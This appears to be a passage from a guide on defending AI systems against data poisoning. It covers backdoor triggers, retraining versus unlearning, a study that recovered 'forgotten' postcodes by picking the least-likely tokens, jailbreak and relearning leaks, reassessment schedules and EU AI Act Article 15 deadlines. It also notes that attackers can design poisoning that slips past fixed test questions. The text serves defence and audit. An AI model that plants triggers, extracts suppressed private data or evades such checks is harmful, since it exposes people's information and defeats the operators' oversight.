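For the sorting model that misfiles tickets mentioning a blue folder, the company can return to the previous version today and retrain without the 40 suspicious tickets this week. It can't do either with the large model it rents, but it can ask the provider to fix it.

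How well retraining works depends on how much of the poison the search found. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model. If staff had found only 30 of the 40 tickets, the other ten might have been enough to teach the model the phrase again. Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method for when the owner has identified only some of the poison. It reduced average accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

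Developers can also prepare for removals before training. In SISA training, they divide the data into parts and save checkpoints, so they have to repeat only some of the training after a deletion. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), SISA takes too many resources to be practical for large language models. The heat pump company doesn't need it for its small model.

Unlearning has worked inconsistently on poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers whose owners had already identified the poison, and the results depended heavily on the type of attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

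### Does unlearning erase information or hide it?

Some unlearning methods change the prompt, and others adjust the word probabilities while the model generates text. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can undo the protection. Hu, Tian and colleagues tested five methods that do change the weights in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026).

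Researchers invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, social insurance number and postcode, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then used different methods to make the model forget some of them. After one method, the model usually wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode. But by picking the letter or digit that the model scored as least likely at each step, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes.

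This works because the method penalised the model for giving the correct characters. The model learned to rank them last, so it had to keep information about which characters were correct.

The same effect could mislead an assessor who uses the exposure score for canaries. A six-digit code that ranks last among a million candidates has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1,000,000) = 0 bits, which looks like perfect forgetting, but a model with no information about the code would rank it last only one time in a million. After unlearning, the assessor should check whether the canary ranks unusually low as well as unusually high.

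The 97% is the study's most striking result, but it applies to only one method and one type of information, and the model had been deliberately trained to memorise the data. The auditors also needed the token scores, which a customer who sees only finished answers doesn't have. However, their recovery method was very simple, so a better one might find more.

Customers may have other ways to recover the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which unlearned models still leaked information when people rephrased a question, translated it or added a jailbreak. It also examines relearning, in which further training restores information that unlearning seemed to have removed. This evidence supports treating unlearning as suppression unless tests of the weights show otherwise. If a customer's phone number has got into the company's reply-drafting model, it is better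 to return to the original open model and fine-tune it again without the number.

### When to assess again

Most changes call for only part of the assessment.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New source or connector | Provenance checks, the scan for personal data, and planted documents sent through the new route |
| New embedding model, splitter or number of retrieved passages | Planted-document tests, and the thresholds of detectors that use similarity |
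| New permission scheme or group of users | The matrix of accounts and canary documents |
| New language model or system prompt | Tests of false answers and disclosure |
| New fine-tuning run | Comparison with the previous model, suspected triggers, extraction, and anything the company had tried to unlearn |
| Memory switched on or shared between users | Tests over a series of sessions |

Some changes happen without the company's decision, because the web crawl adds new pages every week and a provider may update a rented model without much notice. The company could run a fixed set of questions every week, including the 40 about the pressure limit, and investigate if the answers change. It should also schedule a fuller assessment at least once a year, since attackers who know the fixed questions can design attacks that don't affect those answers.

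### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

EU law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data (data poisoning). The same requirement covers poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

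A false page in a retrieval corpus doesn't fit the Act's description of data poisoning, which mentions only training data. It probably falls under the general duty to resist manipulation, and perhaps under the wording on inputs. The article requires measures suited to the risks but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider needs to be able to explain why its tests and repairs were enough.

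These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I

Annex III covers AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use before the new dates generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A change that prompts a new assessment may therefore bring an older system under the law, though the provision doesn't define a significant change.

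The amendment also treats a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system satisfies certain conditions. The Commission's research centre, the JRC (2023), concluded that protections outside the model may make up for the limits of current methods for securing models, but that some systems using newer techniques may be unable to comply.

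If the heat pump company used AI to screen job applicants, it would probably have to plan for December 2027. Its support assistant is harder to classify. Under the amendment, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance isn't a safety component of a product, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. An assistant that tells people refrigerant pressures could fit either description, so the company should get legal advice before assuming that Article 15 doesn't apply.
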